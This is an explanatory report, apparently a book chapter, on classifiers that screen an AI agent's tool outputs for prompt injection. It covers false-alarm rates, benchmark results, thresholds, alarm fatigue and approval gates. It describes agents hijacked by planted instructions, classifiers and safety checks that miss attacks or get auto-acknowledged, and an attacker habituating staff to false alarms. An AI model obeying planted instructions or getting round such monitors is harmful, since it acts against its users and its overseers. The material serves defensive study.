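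## How do injection classifiers screen what an agent reads, and how often are they wrong?

Reviewers have fewer dangerous requests to catch if an injection classifier flags planted instructions before the agent reads them. For example, the classifier should flag an email in the office assistant's inbox that tells the assistant to forward the customer list.

Injection classifiers look for instructions addressed to an AI agent, which is a narrower job than finding every harmful email. The fraudster who sent a new refund account in Hartley's name could have written an ordinary business request with no such instructions. A classifier that flagged every request like that would flag much of a working inbox, so some harmful emails will always be left for the approval gate.

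### From text to score

Most injection classifiers are small language models. Developers make them by further training an existing text model, such as Microsoft's DeBERTa, on examples of harmless and injected text. A typical classifier has 184 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while general-purpose models have billions.

A classifier can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen classifiers with windows of 512 to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). A long email thread can easily exceed 512 tokens. Some classifiers score only the text that fits. Others, including Meta's Prompt Guard models, split the text into segments and score each one. For these, Liu used the highest segment score as the score for the whole text.

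If one flagged segment is enough to flag a whole document, longer documents are more likely to cause false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments will flag 9.6% of harmless ten-segment documents, assuming its errors are independent. *PIShield* (2025) reports extremely high false-positive rates on long harmless texts for three detection methods with other designs, DataSentinel, AttentionTracker and TaskTracker.

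The classifier gives a score between 0 and 1, which the harness compares with a threshold, often 0.5. If the score is higher, the harness can drop the tool output, stop the task and ask a person, or pass the output on with a warning, as Claude Code does.

### Detection at a fixed false-positive rate

Raising a classifier's threshold reduces false alarms but lets more injections through. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off for the first version of Prompt Guard on about 24,000 test prompts.

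| Threshold | Injected prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22.8% | 2.9% |
| 0.999 | 17.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.99988 | 12.8% | 1.0% |

A classifier's detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of injected items it flags, which equals one minus the FNR. This rate changes with the threshold, so two classifiers' rates are comparable only at the same FPR, often 1%. To measure the rate at that FPR, researchers find the score that 1% of harmless items exceed, then calculate the share of injected items that exceed it too. By this measure, Prompt Guard's detection rate was 12.8%. Meta had reported 71% at the same FPR on its own test data, so the measured rate depends heavily on the choice of test data.

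Many developers instead report accuracy, the share of items a classifier labels correctly, on a test set with equal numbers of harmless and injected items. Suppose classifier A flags 99% of injected items and 9% of harmless ones, while classifier B flags 91% and 1%. Both are 95% accurate on this test set. But an office assistant might read 10,000 harmless tool outputs for every ten injected ones. Classifier A would then raise 900 false alarms and B only 100, but A would catch less than one more injection than B on average.

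Another common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen injected item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, point out that AUC measures how well a classifier ranks items, but developers have to choose a single threshold to use it in a working system. A high AUC doesn't guarantee that a good threshold exists or that developers can find it in advance. In the tests by Jacob and colleagues, Prompt Guard had a higher AUC than another classifier, InjecGuard (0.874 against 0.765), but InjecGuard detected more injections at a 1% FPR (20.4% against 12.8%).

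Even an excellent classifier catches far fewer injections as the permitted false positive rate (FPR) falls. The best one that Jacob and colleagues trained had an AUC of 0.998. It caught 94.8% of injections at a 1% FPR, 65.3% at 0.1%, and 47.5% at 0.05%.

The researchers chose each threshold using the same data they tested on, which they later acknowledged they should have avoided. This makes the results somewhat better than a company would get, because a company has to set its threshold before it knows what its agent will read.

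Meta's *LlamaFirewall* (2025), which describes the second version of Prompt Guard, also compares classifiers by how many attacks still succeed. It first sets each classifier's threshold so that the agent completes 3% less of its work. The lost work is then the same for every classifier, even if one raises its false alarms on outputs that matter more to the task.

### Small classifiers and general models

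A harness can also ask a general-purpose language model whether a tool output tries to redirect the agent. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, did this with several OpenAI models. If the model finds planted instructions, it copies them out. The software then deletes them from the tool output and passes the rest to the agent, so an alarm doesn't have to end the task.

They tested the method on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging app Slack.

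| Screening model | Harmless tool outputs flagged | Injected tool outputs missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% |
| o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.24% | 15.74% |
| ProtectAI's small classifier | 28.41% | 22.03% |

Attackers achieved their goal in 54.5% of cases against an agent running on GPT-4.1 without screening, and in none when GPT-4.1 also screened the tool outputs. A model can therefore recognise planted instructions that it would follow when working as the agent. But the test used only four kinds of attack, and simpler wordings of the screening question worked poorly.

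Liu got weaker results with two much smaller general models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model saw the user's request and one tool output, and had to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. The score was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". At a 1% false positive rate, Qwen caught 57.4% of AgentDojo's injections and Llama caught 55.3%, both less than the best small classifiers. This is consistent with Shi and colleagues' finding that larger models generally screen better. Neither study included the most capable models of 2026.

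A general model looks for what its instructions describe. Liu told both models to look for attempts to cause actions and to ignore ordinary requests between people, which suits an inbox. On another benchmark, BIPIA, the Qwen model caught 69% and 61% of two groups of attacks in code, but only 1% of injections that changed how the assistant answered the user's question. Liu tested only one wording of the instructions, so the gap may come from the wording, the model or both.

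Small classifiers are much faster than general models. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) timed its classifier at about 15 milliseconds per item and GPT-4o at 7.9 seconds. At those speeds, checking fifty emails one after another takes less than a second with the classifier and more than six minutes with GPT-4o. These timings are two years old, but screening with a general model still adds another model call for every tool output.

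A small classifier usually receives only the tool output, so it can't check whether an instruction fits what the user wanted. Liu also gave the user's request to one classifier, Sheltron, which can accept it as a separate input. Sheltron then flagged 26.0% of harmless AgentDojo outputs, up from 10.6%, and caught fewer injections when its false positive rate was held at 1%. Its developers don't document this use, so Sheltron may not have been trained to handle the request.

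### Fifteen classifiers on an agent's tool outputs

To measure false alarms, researchers need tool outputs that they know are harmless. AgentDojo includes a correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model or any planted text and recorded what the tools returned. This produced 339 harmless outputs from 97 tasks. The same method produced 1,533 harmless outputs from the 675 retail and airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service.

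To produce the injected outputs, Liu planted AgentDojo's attacks in the data, reran the same calls, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. An earlier attempt had searched each output for the attack's exact words, but AgentDojo reformats long text, so the search labelled every output containing one of the attacks as "harmless". Correct alarms on those outputs would have counted as false.

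The table shows five of the fifteen classifiers on AgentDojo. The first two columns of figures use each classifier's default threshold, and the last uses the threshold that gives a 1% FPR on tool outputs. A task counts as blocked if the classifier flags at least one of the task's harmless outputs.

| Classifier | FPR on tool outputs | Blocked tasks | Injections detected at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
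| ProtectAI v2 (2024) | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% |
| PIGuard (2025) | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M (2025) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% |
| Wolf Defender (2026) | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% |
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% |

One of the blocked tasks is to change a password and then pay a bill. After the change, the tool returns "Password updated." PIGuard gives this output a score of 1.00, the highest possible, although no attacker was involved and the message contains no instruction. If the harness drops flagged outputs, the agent gets no confirmation that the password change worked.

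Raising PIGuard's threshold reduces false alarms but makes it miss far more injections. In the detection test, the default threshold caught 73.1% of injected outputs and flagged 20.0% of harmless ones (a different mix than the 339 clean outputs). With the threshold set to flag only 1% of harmless outputs, PIGuard caught just 2.1% of injected ones. Many harmless outputs score so high that a threshold that lets them through also lets through nearly all the injections.

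Some of the figures are less precise than they look. Zero false alarms in 339 outputs is consistent with a true false positive rate of nearly 1%, and Horizon-Labs did flag 0.7% of harmless outputs on τ-bench. The detection test on AgentDojo had 585 harmless outputs, so the 1% threshold depends on only about six of them. For the Llama model, a few high-scoring harmless outputs widened the estimate's 95% interval to 27–75%.

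Attackers who adapt to a particular classifier lower its detection rate, so all of these detection figures are upper bounds. The false-positive rates don't depend on the attacker, but they come from simulations with artificial data that is tidier than real web pages and long documents.

Liu is the paper's only author and used Claude to write the code, run the experiments and draft the text. The code is public, so others can check the results. The 30.1% false positive rate for ProtectAI v2 is close to the 28.4% that Shi and colleagues measured for a ProtectAI classifier on AgentDojo, which gives that result some independent support.

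### Which test results carry over?

Liu's results suggest that trying a classifier on ordinary emails is a poor way to choose one for an office assistant. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages, but 30.1% of tool outputs on AgentDojo and 66.9% on τ-bench. Qualifire Sentinel had the opposite problem, flagging 18.2% of a mixture of emails, web pages and software documentation, but less than 1% of the tool outputs on either benchmark.

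The difference lies partly in how tools present information. An email tool may return the sender, date and text as labelled fields, with punctuation that would look odd in prose. AgentDojo and τ-bench format these fields differently, but the classifiers that raised the most false alarms on one tended to do so on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.67 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). Individual rates could still change a lot, as with Prismor, which flagged 6.5% of harmless outputs on AgentDojo and 46.2% on τ-bench.

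Detection rates carried over less well. The next table gives the share of injections that six classifiers caught at a 1% false positive rate on AgentDojo, τ-bench and BIPIA. BIPIA places attacks in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

| Classifier | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
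| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

PIGuard ranked first of the fifteen classifiers on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo. Across all fifteen, the rank correlation between those two benchmarks was 0.01. Between AgentDojo and τ-bench it was 0.28, which with so few classifiers could be chance or a modest real relationship. τ-bench has no built-in attacks, so Liu chose which ones to use and where to put them, and other choices might have favoured other classifiers.

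A company risks choosing a classifier based on a benchmark that resembles the classifier's training data. Liu notes that Mozilla.ai concluded in 2025, from BIPIA's email and table tasks, that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in the half of BIPIA meant for training. The data included none of the attacks from the test half, so PIGuard hadn't memorised them, but it had been trained on the same kinds of emails and tables, with attacks produced in the same way.

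Liu argues that the form of the training inputs matters more than the particular attacks in them. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. Inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the items with attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of the items with attacks it hadn't. Training on the attacks gave it no visible advantage, although the comparison includes only nine attacks it hadn't trained on. Horizon-Labs was trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Liu found no copies of the benchmarks' attacks in the parts of its training data that contained injections, but it still led both agent benchmarks.

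This explanation fits PIGuard and Horizon-Labs well, but those are the only two classifiers whose training data Liu could check. It fits others less well. Prompt Guard 2's documentation doesn't mention training on agent data, yet the classifier raised almost no false alarms and caught more than half of the injections on both agent benchmarks. Sheltron's documentation does mention agent data, but Sheltron flagged 10.6% of harmless AgentDojo outputs and caught only 20.1% of the injections there. Training on inputs that look like tool outputs probably helps, but a buyer can't judge a classifier only by whether its documentation mentions such training.

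A company can measure false alarms as Liu did, by replaying harmless tasks through its own tools. This test doesn't require any attacks. For the office assistant, the company would run typical inbox searches and calendar changes on data that staff have checked, then count the flagged outputs and the tasks they would block.

### How formatting causes false alarms

Some false alarms come from formatting that a harness can remove before it calls the classifier. Liu found that the software documentation PIGuard had flagged was full of tables, badges and links. Removing this markup reduced the false positive rate on such documents from 24.6% to 5.6% for PIGuard and from 9.8% to 4.2% for ProtectAI v2.

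A similar change reduced false positives on tool outputs. When Liu removed the field names and left only the values, PIGuard's false positive rate in the AgentDojo detection test fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught almost the same share of injections. The office assistant's harness could send the classifier the text of an email without labels such as "sender" and "message_id".

Sheltron accepts a label for where its input came from. When Liu labelled τ-bench's outputs as tool results instead of "other", Sheltron's false positive rate fell from 85.6% to 4.4%. A company that didn't set the label might wrongly conclude that the classifier was useless.

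Some classifiers perform poorly even on cleaner inputs. With the field names removed, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's injections at a 1% false positive rate, and ProtectAI v2 caught 13.2%.

### Harmless text with suspicious words

Classifiers can also learn to react to particular words. Attacks often contain words such as "ignore", so a classifier can do well in training by flagging any text that contains it. The office assistant's classifier would then wrongly flag a customer's message that says "please ignore my last message".

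Li and Liu built a test called NotInject to measure this problem. They compared word frequencies in attacks and harmless prompts to find words that were unusually common in attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed irrelevant words from the list. Finally, a language model wrote 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the remaining words, and the researchers checked that the sentences were safe. (The number matches Liu's 339 tool outputs only by coincidence.)

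The first Prompt Guard flagged more than 99% of these sentences, and ProtectAI v2 flagged 43%. In one example, ProtectAI v2 flagged a question about whether the user could ignore a warning in their code, and it gave nearly all its weight to the word "ignore".

Li and Liu also tried to correct the problem in their own classifier, InjecGuard. They fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They generated 1,000 harmless sentences containing those tokens and retrained the classifier from scratch. The share of NotInject sentences it flagged fell from 36% to 13%, and it detected slightly more attacks.

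That improvement didn't prevent false alarms on tool outputs. Liu found that InjecGuard and PIGuard give identical scores, so effectively the same classifier flagged 13% of NotInject's sentences and 29.5% of AgentDojo's outputs. A test of obvious trigger words like "ignore" could easily miss mistakes such as flagging "Password updated.", which contains none.

Newer safety models do better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that its own model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none of the sentences. Qwen3Guard flagged none of those with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three. Granite did worst, flagging 1.8% of those with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. But a model can also score well on this test because it flags few inputs of any kind, including attacks. In Li and Liu's tests, Llama Guard 3 flagged 0.3% of the harmless sentences but caught only 28.3% of attacks.

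### Harmless text about security

Language models wrote NotInject's sentences to include suspicious words, so real messages may differ. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested classifiers on 872 harmless prompts from public collections, chosen because they discussed subjects such as security, instructions or how AI models behave. They also wrote 600 harmless prompts meant to be especially confusing.

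The best of the three classifiers trained for the study had an F1 score of 0.988 on ordinary test data (F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1). It wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 31.4% of the public security-related prompts and 48.1% of the specially written ones.

Shire and Kim tried the full range of thresholds for all three classifiers, but no threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging no more than 10% of the public security-related prompts. With F1 at that level, the best classifier's lowest flag rate was 22.6% on average. In one training run, it gave 32.1% of all the harmless security-related prompts a score of 0.9 or higher, so a threshold high enough to pass them would also have passed many attacks.

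Additional training helped only with text that resembled the new examples. After the researchers added 419 harmless security-related prompts to the training data, the best classifier flagged 0.1% of their specially written prompts, but its rate on the public prompts fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%. A developer who tested only on the specially written prompts would have concluded that the problem was solved. The researchers didn't try adding examples similar to the public prompts, which might have worked better.

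Formatting increased false alarms here too. Shire and Kim altered harmless prompts from the security-related set by wrapping them in the kind of data structure that tools return, surrounding them with other text, or adding an official-sounding opening. The best classifier flagged 81% of the altered prompts.

These rates come from a test designed to provoke mistakes, so they don't predict how often a classifier would raise false alarms in an ordinary office. The benchmark also uses individual prompts, not tool outputs. Shire and Kim also calculated how many alarms would be correct at the much lower false positive rate on ordinary prompts. For the best classifier, 89% would be correct if one prompt in ten were an attack, but only 7% if one in 1,000 were.

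An office assistant at a bakery might rarely see security-related text, but one in an IT department would regularly read password notices, warnings about suspicious emails and instructions for staff. The department should include those messages when it tests a classifier.

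## What does a false alarm cost, and where should the threshold sit?

Suppose the injection classifier flags a customer's harmless email in the office assistant's inbox because it contains "please ignore my last message". The harm depends on what the harness does with the flag. It can drop the email, stop the task, ask a person, remove the suspicious text, or give the email to the agent with a warning.

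### Five responses to a flag

| Response | What a false alarm costs | What a miss allows |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the output | The agent works without the email, and may fail or repeat a step | The agent reads the planted text as ordinary data |
| Stop the task | The user loses the rest of the task | The task runs to its end |
| Ask a person | An interruption, and some of the person's attention to the next alarm | The agent carries on and nobody looks |
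| Clean the text | Part of the email, possibly the part the user needed | The agent reads planted text that has supposedly been through a filter |
| Warn the agent and continue | Some extra caution | The agent reads the planted text without a warning |

An injection that the classifier misses reaches the agent under all five responses, and only a check on the agent's actions can still stop it. After a correct alarm, dropping the email keeps the injected text away from the agent, while a warning relies on the same model that the attacker is trying to mislead.

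Dropping flagged outputs is simple, but it can greatly reduce how many tasks the agent completes. The AgentDojo benchmark includes a detector that does this, and Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o as the agent in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). Without attacks, the detector reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 83% to 41%. It cut the attack success rate from 58% to 8%, but the share of users' tasks completed under attack also fell, from 50% to 21%, probably because dropping an output removes the user's data along with the planted text.

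A dropped output can even cause a wrong write. If the harness drops the confirmation that an email was sent, the agent may send the email again.

One of OpenAI's sample programs for developers stops if the model requests a safety check. That does little harm in a sample program, but it could leave an office task half done. The assistant might already have deleted Friday's calendar entry but not yet told the Hartley contact.

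Operator, OpenAI's 2025 browser agent, paused when a monitoring model suspected a prompt injection on the screen. OpenAI tuned the monitor to catch as many attacks as possible. It caught 76 of 77 attempts from sessions in which testers played the attacker, and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens, or 0.34%. The detection rate may be overstated, because OpenAI had adjusted the monitor after finding new attacks in one of these sessions, raising detection from 79% to 99% in a day.

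Bhagwatkar and colleagues propose a Sanitizer, a language model that receives the user's request and each tool output, then removes anything in the output that looks like a planted instruction. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded with the Sanitizer, and the agent completed 74% of harmless tasks, down from 83%. That drop is uncertain because each figure has a margin of error of more than five points. The researchers also consider AgentDojo's attacks too weak, so the lack of successful attacks is a poor guide to how the Sanitizer would do against a determined attacker.

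The Sanitizer's mistakes are hard to notice. If it removes "cancel the order" from the customer's email, the agent receives a polite message with no request in it, and the order ships.

The warning in Anthropic's Claude Code tells the agent to treat the flagged content as suspect and return to the user's request. *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's documentation for developers whose agents operate a desktop, describes a similar response, in which Claude checks whether the instruction came from the user. In an earlier version of that documentation, a flag made Claude ask the user to confirm its next action. The newer response avoids interrupting the user but relies more on the model's judgement.

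A warning is only text in the agent's context, like the attack itself. OpenAI tested Operator on 31 attack scenarios that had worked on older versions. The agent was susceptible to 62% of them without protection, 47% with added instructions alone, and 23% after all of OpenAI's changes to the model. A warning about a particular email may work better than a general instruction, and newer models resist attacks better. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* reports that known attacks succeed less than 0.08% of the time in the company's internal tests of its browser agent. That figure covers all the defences together, so it doesn't show how much the warnings contribute.

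### How false alarms add up over a task

False alarms add up over the outputs in a task as they do over the segments of a long document. If a classifier's errors are independent, the share of harmless tasks with at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − FPR)ⁿ

where n is the number of tool outputs in the task. With 20 outputs per task:

| FPR on tool outputs | Harmless tasks with at least one flag |
|---|---|
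| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 30% | 99.9% |

Operator's monitor checked screens, and a browser task can involve many of them. At a false alarm rate of 0.34% per screen, a harmless task with 100 screens would have a 29% chance of at least one needless pause.

Errors may not be independent, though. A classifier that wrongly flags one password notice will probably flag the next, so false alarms may cluster in certain tasks. Liu's measurements can be used to check this because they include both the share of outputs flagged and the share of tasks blocked. Tasks averaged 3.5 outputs in AgentDojo and 2.3 in τ-bench. The third column below applies the formula to those averages.

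| Classifier and benchmark | FPR on tool outputs | Blocked tasks if errors were independent | Blocked tasks measured by Liu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs, τ-bench | 0.7% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Wolf Defender, AgentDojo | 0.9% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Sheltron, AgentDojo | 10.6% | 32.4% | 28.9% |
| PIGuard, AgentDojo | 29.5% | 70.5% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI v2, AgentDojo | 30.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| Prompt Guard 1, AgentDojo | 31.9% | 73.9% | 53.6% |
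| ProtectAI v2, τ-bench | 66.9% | 91.9% | 80.3% |

The formula works well for the classifiers with few false alarms but overestimates how many tasks the others block. Clustered errors explain only part of the overestimate. Tasks also differ in length, and applying the formula to an average length gives too high a figure even when errors are independent.

The close matches in the first two rows are weaker evidence than they look, since Wolf Defender flagged only three outputs, each in a different task. These tasks also have far fewer than 20 outputs. Prompt Guard 1 blocked about as many tasks as it would have if each task had two independent outputs instead of 3.5. If the number of independent outputs in a 20-output task were reduced by the same proportion, a 1% FPR would flag about 11% of tasks instead of 18%. The share can't exceed 20% (20 outputs times 1%), no matter how the errors cluster.

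Clustering also means some employees see more false alarms than others. Someone in sales might never see one, while a colleague who handles password resets sees one in nearly every task.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a classifier that rarely makes mistakes can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one tool output in 10,000 is hostile. The best classifier in Liu's AgentDojo test caught 82% of injections at a 1% FPR. In 10,000 outputs, it would raise about 100 false alarms and catch the one hostile output 82% of the time. The share of alarms that are correct is

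0.0001 × 0.82 / (0.0001 × 0.82 + 0.9999 × 0.01) = 0.8%

or about one alarm in 120.

Intrusion detection systems, which search a network's activity logs for signs of a break-in, ran into this problem decades ago. Axelsson's classic 2000 paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes a hypothetical small office whose computers log 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If the system caught every intrusion and raised one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless events, about 2% would be.

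Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit an intrusion detector more than missed attacks do. In his example, cutting the detection rate from 100% to 70% lowers the share of correct alarms only from 66% to 58%. The same is true of the office assistant's classifier, which catches 82% of injections and is correct in one alarm out of 120. Catching every injection would raise that to about one in 100, while keeping detection at 82% and cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it to one in 13.

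Precision, the share of alarms that are correct in a test, can mislead a buyer. Operator's monitor had 90% precision on OpenAI's set of attacks. If one screen in 10,000 were hostile and the false-positive rate matched what OpenAI measured on ordinary screens, only about one alarm in 35 would be correct.

The result depends heavily on the assumed base rate. At the original 1% FPR, one alarm in 13 would be correct if one output in 1,000 were hostile, and nearly half would be correct if one in 100 were. An inbox open to strangers could reach the higher rates during an attack campaign, while an internal wiki might never contain a hostile page.

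### How false alarms teach people to click through

Suppose an office runs 200 assistant tasks a day, each with 20 outputs. At a 1% false positive rate, the classifier raises about 40 false alarms a day. If one output in 10,000 is hostile, it raises a correct alarm about once every three days. If an employee has to choose whether to continue after each alarm, "Continue" is nearly always the right answer. As with approval requests, a wrong click may have no visible consequence.

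Axelsson expected that a security officer would quickly learn to ignore all alarms if only a small share were correct, even if there were few enough to investigate. He had no experiments on intrusion detection to support this and relied on studies of power stations, factories and ships. Those studies suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings were false. By that standard, most operators would ignore an alarm that is wrong 119 times in 120.

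He also cites old advice that a burglar should strike during working hours, when staff are used to false alarms. An attacker could similarly get an office used to false alarms by sending a week of harmless emails full of words such as "ignore" before the real attack.

Developers can also write code that acknowledges alarms automatically. OpenAI's computer-use service can attach safety checks to an action, and the developer's program has to acknowledge them before the agent continues. In *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer whose agent kept getting these checks on Windows asked how to make it ignore them. One check warned of malicious instructions. It is unclear from the thread whether that alarm was false.

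Steel provides browsers for agents, and its guide *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use* includes starter code that acknowledges every check automatically. The guide tells developers to change this in production and show the checks to a person. If a developer forgets, the classifier will still raise alarms, but nobody will see them.

Jia and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms also cause needless inspections and can lead an organisation to abandon its detector. That would waste useful information, because even if only one alarm in 120 is right, a flagged output is about 80 times more likely than average to be hostile. At 33 seconds per check and $60 an hour, finding one hostile output would cost about $68 of an employee's time, which is cheap if it prevents the theft of a customer list. But people can't stay alert through the 119 checks that find nothing.

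### Asking only before a consequential write

A harness can record each flag and let the agent continue without interrupting anyone. If the agent later proposes a consequential write, the harness holds that write for approval and shows the reviewer the flagged text beside it. For the office assistant, consequential writes might include emailing an outsider, changing bank details or giving someone access to a file.

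Most falsely flagged tasks then finish without a request, because they never reach such a write.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per day | 200 | Assumed |
| Tool outputs per task | 20 | Assumed |
| FPR on tool outputs | 1% | Assumed threshold setting |
| Falsely flagged tasks per day | 36 | Calculated, with independent errors |
| Tasks with a consequential write | 1 in 10 | Assumed |
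| Requests caused by false alarms per day | About 4 | Calculated |

If each false flag stopped its task, the office would lose 36 tasks a day. With this design, the office answers about four requests a day, which takes roughly two minutes at 33 seconds each.

The number of requests depends most on the figure of one task in ten. An assistant that mainly answers customers might send an outside email in half of its tasks, which would raise the number of requests to 18 a day. To get back to four, the company would have to lower the FPR to about 0.2%. A classifier with a 30% FPR would flag nearly every task, so the harness would ask for approval before nearly every consequential write and the flag would add almost no information.

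The estimate also assumes that flagged tasks are no more likely than other tasks to include a consequential write. They may be more likely to, because a task that involves reading a stranger's email often ends with the agent sending a reply.

Whether these requests are more often correct than the original alarms depends on how often the agent follows planted instructions. If it followed all of them, each correct flag would lead to a suspicious write, and about one request in 12 would involve a real attack. If it followed one in ten, about one request in 110 would, which is hardly better than before. Either way, the employee would see four requests a day instead of 40 alarms, and each would show a specific action she could judge.

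The harness should store the flag in its own records, where the agent can't change it, and keep it for as long as the planted text can influence the agent. If the harness condenses a long session or the agent saves notes, the planted text may survive in the summary or notes, so the flag has to stay attached to them.

### When the classifier misses an injection

One objection to this design is that a missed injection never triggers a request. Even at the 82% detection rate, which is an upper bound, nearly one attack in five goes unflagged. Real attacks may also differ from those in benchmarks. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, or manipulating someone with a plausible story, as the fraudster posing as Hartley did.

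The objection is correct if only a flag can trigger an approval request, so consequential writes need their own check, whether or not the classifier has flagged anything. Operator asked for confirmation before purchases and emails even when its monitor detected nothing suspicious. Claude's browser extension, like Claude Code, checks actions separately from incoming content.

In the office example, a full gate is practical because asking before every consequential write would produce only 20 requests a day, up from four. The next table compares three designs, using the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment and the 59.6% rate from Yan's. It counts only attacks that have already hijacked the agent, and it assumes that the classifier and the reviewer miss attacks independently.

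| Design | Daily burden | Hijacked writes stopped at a 13.6% catch rate | Hijacked writes stopped at a 59.6% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only after a flag | 4 requests | 11% | 49% |
| Ask before every consequential write | 20 requests | 14% | 60% |
| Refuse the write after a flag, ask before the others | 4 refusals and 16 requests | 84% | 93% |

Asking the employee about a flagged write loses most of what the classifier catches, because she may approve the write anyway. Refusing the write outright keeps the full 82% but blocks about four tasks a day. The employee can do the blocked step herself or restart the task without the flagged email. A company might refuse outright only for changes to bank details and access rights, and ask about ordinary emails.

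These percentages are probably too high for the third design, since a well-written fraud can fool both the classifier and the person. They may be too low for the first, because a request that quotes a suspicious passage will probably get more attention than a routine one. But in the study by Li and colleagues, only a quarter of participants noticed a problem even when an alert interrupted their work, so we can't rely on a warning to make reviewers notice.

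The flag is most useful for writes that are too common or minor to need a request every time. A flagged write is more likely to be wrong, which can justify asking about it under the cost rule for requests.

### Setting the threshold by what the agent can write

A company can weigh the extra injections that a lower threshold catches against the extra false alarms. Let π be the base rate, B the loss that flagging a hostile output prevents on average, and F the cost of a false alarm. A lower threshold is worthwhile when

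π × (extra share of injections caught) × B > (1 − π) × (rise in FPR) × F

The best classifier that Jacob and colleagues trained shows how quickly the exchange worsens. The last column assumes one hostile output in 10,000.

| Change in FPR | Injections caught | Extra false alarms for each extra injection caught |
|---|---|---|
| From no flagging to 0.05% | 0% → 47.5% | 11 |
| From 0.05% to 0.1% | 47.5% → 65.3% | 28 |
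| From 0.1% to 1% | 65.3% → 94.8% | 305 |

Whether 305 false alarms are too many depends on what happens after each one. If each one blocks a task, at an assumed cost of $20, they cost about $6,100. If an employee answers a 16-second question after each one, they cost about $82. If the employee is questioned only when the task includes a consequential write, as one in ten does, they cost about $8.

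False alarms have to be weighed against the damage a hijacked agent could do. For each kind of agent, the table shows the highest of the three false-positive rates worth accepting. It assumes that the agent obeys one planted instruction in 100, that no other check would stop it, and that reviewers catch 13.6% of the hijacked writes they see. The damage figures are illustrative.

| Worst likely write | Damage | If a flag blocks the task | If every flag asks a person | If a flag only adds a request before a consequential write |
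|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabel the user's own notes | $500 | No flagging | No flagging | 0.05% |
| Send a damaging email | $5,000 | No flagging | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Send out the customer list | $50,000 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Make a large payment | $1,000,000 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The entries would change with different assumptions. An agent that obeyed one instruction in ten would justify more false alarms everywhere, and one behind a good action gate would justify fewer. The column for asking a person at every flag is also too favorable at 1%, because so many alarms would lower the catch rate. Jacob and colleagues tested prompts rather than tool outputs, so a company would have to measure its own rates.

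A company should tolerate more false alarms when the agent can make payments, change access rights or delete the only copy of something than when it can only write drafts or make changes that the user can easily reverse. For drafts and easily reversed changes, a warning to the agent may be enough. An agent with no write tools still needs care if it can leak data through web addresses.

Most agents can make both kinds of write, so a single threshold will be wrong for some writes. The harness can instead store the classifier's score for each output and choose the threshold when the agent proposes a write. For example, after the office assistant reads an email that scored 0.4, the harness lets it add a private calendar entry but holds a change to Hartley's refund account.

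## Can a model review actions in place of a person?

Developers of coding agents increasingly use a second model, an action classifier, to decide whether a write held by the harness should run. Unlike a person, the classifier doesn't tire after fifty requests. In the experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the planted commands, while people refused 13.6%. But those commands were clearly dangerous. A model that replaces people also has to judge actions that look like reasonable steps in the job, and its results on those are much less consistent.

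### How auto mode sorts and judges actions

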